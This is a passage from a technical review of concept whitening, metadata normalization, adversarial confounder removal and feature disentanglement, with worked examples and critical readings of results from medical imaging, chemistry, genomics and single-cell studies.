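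*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that neither score could distinguish models that used only the relevant part of an input from models that also used irrelevant parts. Both scores compare predictions with labels and don't measure which parts of the input the predictions came from. They are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

### Which concepts the classifier uses

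Having a fixed axis for each concept makes it easy to test whether the rest of the network relies on it. Chen and colleagues shuffle the readings on axis j among the test images, leave all other axes alone, and compute

CIⱼ = loss after shuffling / original loss

They call this concept importance. A value of 1 means the shuffling did no harm. To measure a concept's importance for one class, they use only that class's loss. In Places365, "airplane" was important for "airfield" and "book" for "library", while "airplane" had an importance close to 1 for "bedroom".

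A high value is good evidence that the classifier uses the axis. A value near 1 is harder to interpret, because the classifier may get the same information from other axes. In the three-group example above, a classifier could ignore the airplane axis and still recognize every airplane.

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to 9,058 images of skin lesions in a task to predict malignancy. They chose two concepts recorded in the dataset, whether the patient was under 20 and whether the lesion was at least 10 mm across. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on malignant and benign lesions, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without. The age axis had an importance of about 1. The size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

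Neither was nearly as important as the top axis, number 76, which had no label. Judging by the pictures that activated it most, it seemed to respond to lesion borders. In a 2022 talk, Chen and colleagues pointed out that doctors also rank the border above size, and size above age. The agreement is encouraging, but they identified axis 76 by looking at ten pictures, the kind of post-hoc interpretation that concept whitening was supposed to replace. Giving the border its own axis would require a physician to label irregular borders, since the dataset doesn't record them.

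### Concepts that belong together

Whitening keeps the axes uncorrelated, so no two of them can exactly match concepts that often appear together, such as "airplane" and "sky". For such cases, Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraint so that the layer's covariance matrix is block-diagonal instead of the identity, though they left this for future work. Units could then correlate within a block but not across blocks. "Airplane" and "sky" would share one block, and "bed" and "lamp" another, so each general topic would have its own subspace, perpendicular to the rest.

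Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, deal with related concepts without relaxing the constraint. They arrange the concepts in a tree, where "apple" is the parent of varieties such as "Fuji" and "Melrose". Their objective rewards pictures of a parent concept for reading high on its own axis and, with a smaller weight, on the axes of its children:

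Σᵢ [ qᵢᵀmᵢ + (1/Nᵢ) Σ_c q_cᵀmᵢ ]

The inner sum runs over the Nᵢ children c of concept i. Another loss keeps siblings a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to their cousins. Two kinds of apple should therefore end up distinct, but closer to each other than either is to a weed.

The experiments used 9,173 pictures of 21 agricultural categories. Plain concept whitening placed nearly all the images in the same corner of a plot of "Melrose" against "Fuji", and in an early layer the five pictures that scored highest on "Melrose" were weeds. The tree version separated the two varieties much better. With a 50-layer network, accuracy was 69.25% for plain concept whitening and 69.49% for the full method, which is no real difference given the reported spread of more than three points over five runs. The evidence for better separation comes mainly from plots and selected pictures,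 without a numerical purity score.

Medical images pose another problem because a single image often shows several concepts at once, with no boxes marking where each one is. The average representation of images with "irregular streaks" then also reflects the lesions' other features. In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) first train a separate classifier on whole-image concept labels and use its weights to compute a map of where each concept appears. They then average the whitened activations over the locations where the map exceeds a threshold, and use these averages to train Q.

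The experiments used 827 images with 12 concepts from the Derm7pt dataset and 3,230 images with 22 concepts from SkinCon. On Derm7pt, the AUC for diagnosis was 89.48% for a standard network, 86.50% with plain concept whitening and 88.60% with the masks. On SkinCon, the corresponding values were 80.85%, 79.49% and 80.47%. Plain concept whitening therefore lowered the AUC on both datasets, and the masks recovered most of the loss. On Derm7pt, the masked version had slightly higher accuracy than the standard network, at 84.79% against 84.48%, but the test set has only about 124 images, so the difference is less than one image.

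The masks also helped the axes detect their own concepts, raising the average AUC from 74.79% with whole images to 77.40%. Random masks reached 75.93%, so over 40% of the improvement did not depend on knowing where the concept was. Hou and colleagues think random masks help in the same way as hiding random patches of an image, a common technique for improving training. They leave softer orthogonality constraints to future work, as Chen and colleagues did four years earlier.

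### Molecules and crystals

In chemistry, a computer can calculate many useful concepts from a molecule's structure, so nobody has to label them by hand. Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, applied concept whitening to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. They built each concept dataset with a cut-off, such as a molecular weight below 500 or fewer than five hydrogen-bond donors. Max pooling over small regions of an image has no direct equivalent on a graph, so they added versions that average over the highest-scoring atoms.

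Concept whitening layers replaced all three normalization layers in each network, and every experiment was run 15 times. Compared with the original network, the best results raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.97 for predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for predicting toxicity in clinical trials. On a set of 40,000 compounds tested against HIV, the best network had an AUC of 0.80, the same as the original.

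These results use the best of five ways of computing the activation. Depending on which was used, one type of network scored from 0.69 to 0.79 on the HIV data, compared with 0.79 before the change. Some of the chosen concepts also nearly duplicate each other. For the blood-brain barrier, one concept is the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and another is the number of heteroatoms (all atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). Whitening forces the axes for these two concepts to be uncorrelated, so at least one axis must differ a good deal from the concept it is named after. Better accuracy is not evidence that the axes represent the concepts in their labels.

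Proietti and colleagues also found that one additional epoch gave very poor results, and they allowed up to 50. The smaller dataset may explain the difference from Places365. The blood-brain barrier set has only about 2,000 molecules, or roughly 30 batches of 64, so Q would change only once per epoch on Chen and colleagues' schedule of one update every 20 batches.

More recently, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) applied concept whitening to materials science in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*. They studied crystals made of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulfur, and trained a network to identify which of three ways a crystal's layers were stacked. The concepts were three angles between atoms. On 33,520 simulated structures, the network reached 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalization.

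Joseph and colleagues argue that concept whitening is more robust than batch normalization. When they added extreme noise to the concept values, accuracy fell to about 0.72 with concept whitening and 0.68 with batch normalization. With half the data, the networks scored about 0.84 and 0.79. But the batch normalization network had scored 0.82 with only 1% of the data, and more data should not have made it worse. Its accuracy also dropped to 0.68 when the concept loss had a weight of just 0.0001, which should have left it almost an ordinary classifier. Unstable training of the batch normalization network may account for some of concept whitening's advantage.

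Joseph and colleagues then turned to magnetic order, a harder problem, with nine concepts that included the number of electrons in certain shells and the strength of the magnetic coupling between atoms. The network classified 82.6% of the test compounds correctly. To check the concepts, they measured R², the share of a quantity's variance that a latent dimension accounts for. It was about 0.6 for the electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the couplings, so the dimension that best matched a coupling accounted for at most half of its variance.

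## Removing the effect of metadata from features

Whitening removes correlations among a layer's units. Similar linear algebra can remove the correlation between those units and metadata, such as a patient's age.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and the patients in the training data are older than the healthy controls. Ageing changes the brain even in healthy people, so the network can separate the two groups fairly well by estimating age. It will tend to miss the disease in younger patients. Age is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the input (the scan) and the target (the diagnosis). Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, suggest that such an age gap may arise because the disease speeds up ageing or because the study recruited older patients than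 controls.

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, measured the effect with scans of 122 people with HIV (average age 51) and 223 controls (average age 45). In a subset where the two groups had the same ages, an ordinary network detected 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones.

Statisticians often deal with a confounder such as age by matching patients and controls on it, which leaves less data, or by subtracting its effect from each measurement before fitting a model. Subtraction needs measurements that are fixed in advance, but a network's features change throughout training. Routine hospital scans add to the problem because, as *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* points out, they vary more than research scans in technical settings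 and patient populations.

### Regression inside the network

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, moved the subtraction into a layer of the network. Let f be one unit's values for a set of people, m their metadata and y their labels. The layer fits

f = β_m m + β_y y + r

by least squares, where r is whatever neither variable explains. It then passes f − β_m m on to the next layer, so it removes only the metadata part.

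Suppose four people have ages m = (−1, −1, 1, 1), where −1 is young and 1 is old, and diagnoses y = (−1, 1, −1, 1), where 1 is ill. The feature f = 2y + 3m then has values (−5, −1, 1, 5). Age and diagnosis are uncorrelated, so β_m = m·f/4 = 3 and β_y = y·f/4 = 2. Subtracting 3m from f leaves (−2, 2, −2, 2), which is 2y.

In this example, a regression on age alone would also have given a coefficient of 3, but it would not if ill people were older on average. If m and y had a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient would be 4, because it would include part of the effect of the disease. Subtracting 4m would then leave 2y − m, which falls with age among people with the same diagnosis. Including the label in the regression avoids this overcorrection. The corrected feature, 2y, would still have a correlation of 0.5 with age, but only because ill people are older.

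Now suppose every ill person is old and every healthy person is young, so y = m. The feature is then 5m, and any two coefficients that add up to 5 fit it perfectly. Subtracting 3m would be right, but a coefficient of 5 for m fits equally well, and subtracting 5m would also remove the effect of the disease. In the least-squares formula β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf, where the columns of X are m and y, the matrix XᵀX becomes [[4, 4], [4, 4]], which has no inverse. A nearly perfect correlation ρ also makes the estimated coefficients unreliable, because their variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²). The variance is about 5 times its uncorrelated value at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times at ρ = 0.99. The only real solution is more varied data, such as scans of some younger patients.

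During training, the layer sees a batch of M examples instead of all N. Metadata and labels don't change, so Lu and colleagues compute (XᵀX)⁻¹ once from the whole training set and use the batch only for the part that involves features:

β ≈ N(XᵀX)⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ

Here xᵢ holds the metadata and label of example i. At test time, the layer uses a running average of β from training. It subtracts only the metadata part, so it needs the metadata but not the label. A hospital, for example, would have to supply each patient's age.

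Small batches make the estimate of β noisy. The four people above can form six batches of two. Four of these give the correct β_m of 3, but the other two give 5 and 1, and in both cases the subtraction turns the whole feature into zeros.

### What the layer removed

Lu and colleagues used distance correlation to check how much metadata remains in the features. It measures how strongly the distances between examples' features are correlated with the distances between their metadata values, after both sets of distances are centred. It is zero only if features and metadata are independent, and it also works for whole vectors of features. In the earlier example where x is −1, 0 or 1 and a second unit is x², the covariance is zero but the squared distance correlation is about 0.32.

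The table shows the squared distance correlation and the task score in four experiments, for a network without normalization layers and for the best version with Metadata Normalization. The task score is accuracy, except for videos, where it is mean average precision.

| Task | Metadata | Distance correlation without | Distance correlation with | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
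| Synthetic images | Brightness of a distracting blob | 0.479 | 0.003 | 94.1% | 83.4% |
| Gender from faces | Skin shade | 0.10 | 0.07 | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Actions in videos | Scene | 0.307 | 0.182 | 42.4% | 40.3% |
| Diagnosis from brain scans | Source of the scan | 0.26 | 0.06 | 37.8% | 47.5% |

The drop in accuracy on synthetic images is the desired result. Two groups of 1,000 images differed in the strength of some relevant blobs and of one distracting blob, and the ranges of the two groups overlapped by a third. A classifier can reach 83.3% accuracy using only the relevant blobs and 94.4% using the distracting blob as well. The ordinary network came close to 94.4%. But the layer needed batches of 2,000 images, the entire dataset, to get this result. With batches of 200, accuracy was 89.5% and the squared distance correlation was 0.181, so the network was still using the distracting blob.

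For the faces, accuracy on the darkest of six skin shades rose from 87.6% to 91.0%. The correlation with shade fell for women's faces, from 0.14 to 0.06, but rose for men's, from 0.05 to 0.08. In the video task, the scene can be a legitimate clue to the action, so removing its effect may have discarded useful information. Some methods avoid this by keeping the bias in a separate subspace.

The brain scans came from three sources, one of which had no HIV patients and another no patients with cognitive impairment. A network could therefore partly predict the diagnosis from traces the scanner left in the images. Metadata Normalization raised the share of healthy controls that the network classified correctly from 8.3% to 41.7%, but lowered the share of people with HIV and no cognitive impairment from 63.0% to 32.4%. Average accuracy improved, though an ordinary network with batch normalization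 already reached 45.6%.

A linear regression can only remove linear effects. In the x² example, where x is the metadata and x² is the feature, it would subtract nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that repeating the correction at several layers gradually removes nonlinear effects too. In the synthetic experiment with batches of 2,000, correcting the convolutional layers as well as a later one reduced the squared distance correlation from 0.028 to 0.003.

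### Smaller batches and data that arrive in stages

*A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) makes the coefficients β trainable. Training alternates between moving β a small step to reduce the squared error ‖f − Xβ‖², with the network fixed, and training the network on its task, with β fixed. Each step starts from the previous β, so the coefficients accumulate information from all the batches instead of depending on a single one.

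They tested this penalty version on 1,262 brain scans from the same three sources, with source, age and sex as metadata. With batches of 20, average accuracy over the four diagnostic groups was 48.8% for an ordinary network, 41.2% with Metadata Normalization and 51.3% with the penalty version. The correlations between the network's outputs and age were 0.431, 0.235 and 0.213, in the same order. With batches of 240, the accuracies were 43.5%, 46.2% and 51.9%. The penalty version was clearly more accurate than Metadata Normalization, but it was only slightly better at removing the effect of age and slightly worse at removing the effect of source. It also had extra normalization layers to stabilize its inputs, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

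Shah and colleagues wanted a layer for continual learning, in which data arrive in stages and the network cannot go back to all the earlier examples. Metadata Normalization needs the metadata of the whole training set in advance. Its batch statistics also fit poorly with transformers, which process the examples of a batch in parallel. Their Recursive Metadata Normalization updates the coefficients after each example:

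K = Px / (1 + xᵀPx)

β_new = β + K(f − xᵀβ)

P_new = P − KxᵀP

Here x holds the example's metadata and label, f − xᵀβ is the error of the current coefficients on that example, and P is a running estimate of (XᵀX)⁻¹. The gain K sets how far the error moves each coefficient. The update also has a version for small batches.

We can run this on the four people above, starting from β = (0, 0) and P = 100I. After the first person, who is young and healthy, β is about (2.49, 2.49), because we can't separate the effects of age and disease from one example. The second person is young and ill, and β becomes (2.99, 1.99), almost the correct (3, 2). If y = m, the coefficients settle near (2.5, 2.5) instead. The starting value of P guarantees an answer even then, but it also produces the equal split, which doesn't come from the data.

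Another weakness of the recursion is that its running totals include features that the network computed with earlier weights, and it can't recompute those features. Shah and colleagues report that the estimate is reliable in practice.

On synthetic images similar to those of Lu and colleagues, with batches of two, Metadata Normalization was 8.1 percentage points from the ideal accuracy, the penalty version 4.7 and the recursive version 0.3. With batches of 1,024, the distances were 1.0, 1.6 and 0.2 points. Metadata Normalization with batches of two also had a squared distance correlation of 0.98 or more with the confounder, compared with about 0.4 for a network with no correction. This is probably because subtracting the wrong multiple of m can add metadata to a feature. For example, if a feature is unrelated to age, subtracting 0.5m makes it depend on age.

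The results on medical images are less clear. Shah and colleagues trained a vision transformer to sort 10,015 images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, in five stages with different age distributions. One recursive layer near the output reduced the squared distance correlation with age from 0.086 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.2%. Adding more recursive layers to every transformer block lowered accuracy to 55% or less and removed less of the age effect. PackNet, a continual-learning method that doesn't use metadata, reached 0.047, so a low correlation didn't require the recursive layer in this case.

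For Alzheimer's disease, Shah and colleagues used 3,880 scans of 573 people, divided by year into five stages, with age and sex as confounders. Among the Alzheimer's patients, the squared distance correlation was 0.25 for an ordinary transformer, 0.24 with the penalty version and 0.09 with the recursive one. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate on average, which they attribute to its use of age and sex. That is plausible, but the layer could also have lowered accuracy by removing signs of the disease.

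They also predicted sex from 10,686 brain scans of children aged nine and ten, with stage of puberty as the confounder because girls were further along. The following table gives the squared distance correlations for boys and girls.

| Method | Accuracy | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Metadata Normalization | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Penalty version | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
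| Recursive version | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Metadata Normalization increased the dependence on puberty here, even with batches of 128. The penalty version did about as well as the recursive one by this measure, but the rates at which it recognized each sex differed by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the recursive version. Ehsan Adeli and Kilian Pohl co-wrote all three papers, so they were comparing successive versions of their own method.

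### Training the encoder against an adversary

Another approach adds a second network, the adversary, that learns to predict the confounder from the representation. The encoder, the part of the main network that computes the representation, learns to make this prediction fail. If L_task is the loss on the main task and L_adv is the adversary's loss, then

the encoder and classifier minimise L_task − λL_adv

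the adversary minimises L_adv

where λ sets the importance of removing the confounder. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced a simple way to train both together in 2015. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes activations forward unchanged, but multiplies gradients by −λ on the way back, so a change that would help the adversary becomes a change that hurts it. In the original domain-adversarial networks, the attribute was the dataset an example came from. Unlike the regression layers, this approach needs no metadata after training.

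An attribute like age needs a different loss. If the adversary predicts age and its loss is the squared error, the encoder can make the loss arbitrarily large by shifting all the predictions, for example by adding 100 years to each, even though the shifted predictions are just as informative about age. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the squared correlation between predicted and true age, which such a shift does not change. In this method, called BR-Net ("bias-resilient neural network"), the adversary is trained to maximize the squared correlation and the encoder to minimize it.

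Correlation is a linear measure, but the adversary can be nonlinear, which allows a stronger guarantee. Let B be the confounder and F the features. Adeli and colleagues prove that if B has zero covariance with every function of F, then the average of B is the same whatever F is. One of those functions is E[B|F], the best prediction of B from the features. Its covariance with B equals its own variance, so if the covariance is zero, the best prediction is a constant. This is weaker than independence, because the spread of B may still depend on F. The proof also assumes an adversary that can find any function, which a real network with limited training cannot do.

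In the HIV study, Adeli and colleagues trained the adversary only on the healthy controls. HIV can speed up brain ageing, so removing all signs of age from the patients' scans could also remove signs of the disease. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.6% with the ordinary network to 74.2% with BR-Net, and the squared distance correlation with age among controls fell from 0.21 to 0.05. With an adversary based on squared error, the correlation was 0.22 and accuracy fell to 64.8%.

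The choice of group used to train the adversary can matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from brain scans of 674 adolescents, again with puberty as the confounder, and tested on 400 of them matched for stage of puberty. Balanced accuracy was 88.5% when the adversary trained only on boys, 84.3% when it trained only on girls and 83.3% when it trained on both, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network. Only the version with the adversary trained only on boys made the features significantly less predictive of puberty.

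Removing several confounders at once seems to be harder. When Vento and colleagues used adversarial training to remove source, age and sex together, with batches of 20, the correlation with source fell from 0.388 to 0.086, but the correlation with age fell only from 0.431 to 0.408. Accuracy dropped to 26.5%, where guessing among the four groups would give 25%.

### Can a new classifier still find the attribute?

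Features can still contain an attribute even if the adversary fails to predict it during training. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on Twitter messages. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict whether a message was positive or negative, with an adversary that predicted the writer's race. The race labels were themselves inferred from location and wording. Both labels were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

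After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design, the attacker, on its output. The attacker reached 56.0% on the same messages and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%. Adversarial training also lowered the attacker's accuracy when the main task was to detect whether a message mentioned another user, from 71.5% to 63.1% for race, from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age.

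A likely explanation for this result is that the adversary has to adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Overfitting does not explain it, since attackers also did better than chance on the encoder's own training data. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some cases and hurt in others. Five adversaries together reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

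Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on the HIV data and got a more encouraging result. They trained a new age predictor from scratch on the controls' features and tested it on controls it had not seen. The correlation between predicted and true age was 0.95 for the ordinary network. After adversarial training it was 0.12, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.17).

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If a yes-or-no attribute is balanced and the classifier gives both answers equally often, 56% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between prediction and truth. Elazar and Goldberg had 10,000 test messages, enough to distinguish a correlation this small from chance, but Zhao and colleagues had only 223 controls. Adversarial training removed most of the information about age from the scans, but their experiment was too small to rule out a weak remaining correlation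 with age.

The same data also give reason for caution about distance correlation. Adeli and colleagues measured a squared distance correlation of only 0.21 between age and the features of an ordinary network, yet Zhao and colleagues could predict age almost perfectly from such features. The representation had 4,096 features, and information concentrated in a few of them may have little effect on the distances between whole vectors. With the recursive layer, the value for Alzheimer's patients was 0.09, but their features could still contain a good deal of recoverable information about age. Training a new predictor on the corrected features would be a stricter test.

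## Storing bias in its own part of the representation

Regression layers and adversaries remove the effect of metadata from a network's features. A network can instead keep the unwanted signal but confine it to a known subspace, which people can inspect or leave out. Gradient masking similarly confines knowledge to chosen parameters in language models.

Confining bias to its own subspace makes most sense when the training targets themselves are biased. Suppose one laboratory's method produces a false signal at certain DNA sequences. A network trained to predict that laboratory's results has to learn the false signal to do well, and it will probably mix the signal into the features that represent biology. With a separate subspace for bias, the network can still fit the biased results during training, and users can drop the subspace afterwards. Rakowski, Monti and colleagues (2024) built such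 a network in *Metadata-guided Feature Disentanglement for Functional Genomics*.

### Metadata that describe the outputs

The training data come from ENCODE, a public collection of experiments on the human genome by many laboratories. Some experiments find where DNA is accessible, meaning open to the proteins that control genes. Others find where a protein called CTCF binds, or where the proteins that DNA winds around have certain chemical marks. The network receives a stretch of 1,152 DNA letters and predicts whether each of 2,106 experiments found a signal there.

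In the brain-scan studies, each input had its own metadata, such as the patient's age, but here the metadata belong to the outputs. Every DNA sequence is an input for all 2,106 experiments, so a sequence has no laboratory or year of its own. A regression layer would therefore have no metadata value to subtract for a given sequence, and an adversary would have no laboratory to predict from the sequence's features.

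Rakowski and colleagues use the metadata to generate the weights of the output layer instead. They divide the metadata into a biological group, such as tissue and life stage, and a technical group, such as laboratory and year. They also divide the features of sequence j into two halves, bⱼ and tⱼ. One small network, ψ_bio, turns the biological metadata of experiment i into weights for the first half, and another, ψ_tech, turns the technical metadata into weights for the second:

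pᵢⱼ = σ(bⱼ · ψ_bio(i) + tⱼ · ψ_tech(i) + cᵢ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of a signal, σ converts any number into a probability, and cᵢ is a constant for each experiment.

Suppose each half has one feature, b for biological and t for technical, and two laboratories study the same tissue in the same way. The biological weight is the same for both, say 2, but the technical weights are 1 and −1. Before adding the constant and applying σ, the two scores for a sequence are 2b + t and 2b − t, so any difference between them comes from t. Two experiments with identical metadata have identical weights, so they rank all sequences in the same order.

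### Making the halves independent

Separate weights don't prevent the two halves from learning the same features. Rakowski and colleagues therefore add two adversaries, one that predicts the technical features from the biological ones and one that does the reverse. The adversaries learn to make the squared correlations between predicted and actual features as large as possible, while the main network minimises

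prediction error + λ · (sum of squared correlations)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. BR-Net used the same kind of loss to remove age from brain scans, but its adversary needed to know each person's age. These adversaries only need the features.

The penalty can be zero even when two values are dependent, so the paper's claim that it ensures independence in a general sense, limited only by the capacity of the adversaries, is a little too strong. In the X-shaped cloud described earlier, b equals a or −a with equal probability, so the best prediction of either from the other is always zero. The penalty would then be zero too, although each value determines the size of the other.

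A separate test gives better evidence of whether the halves are independent. Rakowski and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to distinguish real pairs of halves from pairs in which the halves came from different sequences. If the halves are independent, the classifier can do no better than chance. Its accuracy was almost 90% without a penalty, 75% with a penalty on the covariances between the halves, and 50% with the adversaries. A random forest could miss a weak dependence, but the adversaries clearly removed much of the dependence that the covariance penalty left.

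The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on the ENCODE data as long as λ stayed below 0.1. Generating the output weights from metadata reduced it more, possibly because the formula only adds the biological and technical contributions, so it can't represent a laboratory effect that occurs in one tissue but not in another.

### Do the biological features predict better?

An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity. Rakowski and colleagues froze their networks and trained logistic regressions on the features to recognise enhancers in 13 tissues. The enhancers came from FANTOM5, a project that identified them with a different kind of experiment, so artefacts specific to ENCODE should not help much. The table gives the average AUC. An ordinary network, with no metadata and no division into halves, reached 0.68.

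| Penalty strength λ | Biological half | Technical half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Without the penalty, the halves are almost equally useful, so dividing the metadata does little to separate the features. At λ = 0.001, the gap between the halves grows from 0.01 to 0.06, mostly because the technical half gets worse. At λ = 0.1, both halves lose much of their information about enhancers.

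Leaving out the technical half at λ = 0.001 therefore doesn't reduce performance on this task, but it doesn't improve on an ordinary network either. If technical bias had seriously harmed the ordinary network, the biological half should have outperformed it. Results are similar on a second set of enhancers, from the VISTA database, with AUCs of 0.65 for both the biological half and the ordinary network and 0.62 for the technical half. An AUC of 0.62 is well above chance, so the technical half still contains information about biology, or about technical properties that correlate with it.

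The second task was to find genetic variants (small changes in the DNA sequence) that matter. The researchers ran the original and changed sequences through the network and compared the predictions. They could also swap in only the biological features of the changed sequence and keep the technical features of the original, or the reverse. This is an advantage of confinement, because they could not have measured how much of a predicted effect was technical if the network had deleted the technical signal.

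They then selected the variants with the largest predicted effects and measured enrichment, the odds of being a true variant among those selected divided by the odds among the rest. In the strictest selection from GTEx, a dataset of variants linked to gene activity, enrichment was 1.43 for the biological half, 1.32 for the technical half and 1.42 for the ordinary network. In the strictest selection of rare variants from another database, gnomAD, the values were 1.77, 1.66 and 1.71, respectively.

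Rakowski and colleagues say that the biological features consistently did better than the ordinary network. They did better in all six comparisons, but the difference was only 0.01 in five of them, and the technical half had the highest enrichment in one. The tables give no margins of error. The technical half looks worse at picking out the most extreme variants, but the evidence that separation improves predictions is weak.

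### What the two halves respond to

The network ties some features directly to a single metadata value, such as "accessible DNA" in the biological half or "DNase-seq", a method of measuring accessibility, in the technical half. Rakowski and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that scores how much each input letter contributes to a feature, to see what these features respond to. They began with HEY2, a protein that helps control early heart development and binds to a characteristic short sequence, or motif. In scores averaged over 40 sequences, the motif stood out for "accessible DNA" but not for "DNase-seq".

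The technical features also showed no response to most of the binding sites in a set of 100 sequences from heart tissue. But across 4,457 sequences with a CTCF motif, the technical features responded to the motif as well. The plots also contained regular peaks unrelated to motifs, probably because of the network's convolutions, so the researchers had to subtract a baseline.

The metadata may explain why CTCF appears in both halves. In this collection, every experiment on accessible DNA used either DNase-seq or ATAC-seq, and every other experiment used ChIP-seq. The biological label "accessible DNA" therefore applies to exactly the same experiments as the technical label "DNase-seq or ATAC-seq". If a motif makes DNA accessible, the network can represent this in either half and predict equally well. Only differences between DNase-seq and ATAC-seq experiments are clearly technical here. The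 HEY2 result is encouraging, but the design did not guarantee it.

### Separating the known properties of single cells

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Each cell has its own metadata, such as the donor, tissue and instrument. Several models store each known property in its own part of the representation and everything else in a separate part.

*Disentanglement of single-cell data with biolord* (Piran, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that represents each known property of a cell by its own vector and all the unknown properties by one more. A generator network rebuilds the cell's gene activity from these vectors. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the amount of information in the unknown part. If a label already gives the cell's type, repeating the type in the unknown part increases the penalty without improving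 reconstruction, so training pushes it out. Biolord can isolate a bias only if somebody has recorded it, because the unknown part can still mix unrecorded batch effects (technical differences between groups of samples) with random noise and unrecognised biology.

Because the parts are separate, researchers can change one property and keep the rest. Piran and colleagues tested this with biolord on about 650,000 cancer cells exposed to 188 compounds. They took untreated cells, replaced the drug vector with that of a drug absent from training, and predicted the cells' gene activity. Biolord can represent a new drug because it computes the vector from the drug's chemical features. For nine new drugs at the highest dose, the predictions had an average r² of 0.76 with the real measurements, compared with 0.51 for an earlier model, chemCPA, that had extra training data. With only 10% of the data,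 biolord reached 0.63.

Biolord also predicted the effects of altering genes better than a specialised model called GEARS. For single genes absent from training, its normalised error was 0.37, against 0.47 for GEARS. The gap was smaller for pairs in which both genes were new, at 0.50 against 0.53. Accurate predictions are good evidence that the parts can be recombined, but they don't show that each part contains only the property it is named after.

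Piran and colleagues also applied biolord to liver cells from mice infected with a malaria parasite. They switched the status of healthy cells to "infected" in the model and looked at which genes changed. Immune and stress genes became more active, as an earlier analysis had found. That analysis compared infected and uninfected cells only when they matched in location and time, while biolord could use all the healthy cells.

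Inecik, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *TarDis*, separate the properties more directly. Their model is a variational autoencoder that reserves eight latent variables for each chosen property and leaves 24 for everything else. For each cell and each property k, training picks two other cells at random, one with the same value of the property (+) and one with a different value (−). It then minimises, with a weight on each term,

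d(zₖ, zₖ⁺) − d(zₖ, zₖ⁻) + d(z₀, z₀⁻) − d(z₀, z₀⁺)

where zₖ is the reserved part, z₀ is the unreserved part and d is a distance. In the part reserved for disease, for example, the first two terms pull sick cells towards each other and away from healthy ones. The last two do the opposite in the unreserved part, so that a cell's position there reveals less about whether it is sick.

The effect of the last two terms depends on the distance d. If d is the squared distance, with equal weights and equal numbers of sick and healthy cells, these terms average out to the squared distance between the means of the two groups. They are smallest when the means coincide, even if one group is much more spread out than the other. Inecik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and discuss alternatives that also compare the spread, but their published settings for the malaria data use squared error.

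For a continuous property such as age or dose, TarDis drops the terms for cells with the same value and weights the others by how much the values differ. The reserved part then orders cells by age or dose, without dividing them into arbitrary groups.

On the malaria data, TarDis scored nearly 0.9 and outperformed the models it was compared with. The score measures how much more information each reserved part contains about its own property than about the others. However, Inecik and colleagues had tuned the model's settings on the same dataset with the same measure. The measure also doesn't cover the unreserved part, where leftover bias would do the most harm.

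A test on 841,922 cells from human embryos compared four models using only the unreserved part of the representation. The scores measured how well cells of the same type stayed together and how well technical differences disappeared. TarDis-1 reserved parts for technical properties, including donor and instrument, and TarDis-2 also reserved parts for sex, age and organ. The other two models, scVI and scANVI, are standard autoencoders for single-cell data.

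| Model | Biology preserved | Technical effects removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| scVI | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
| scANVI | 0.701 | 0.523 | 0.629 |
| TarDis-1 | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.616 |
| TarDis-2 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.637 |

TarDis-2 has the highest total, only 0.008 above scANVI. ScANVI preserved biology better, as expected, because it learns from cell-type labels. Training TarDis to separate three properties takes about 1.8 times as long as training scVI.

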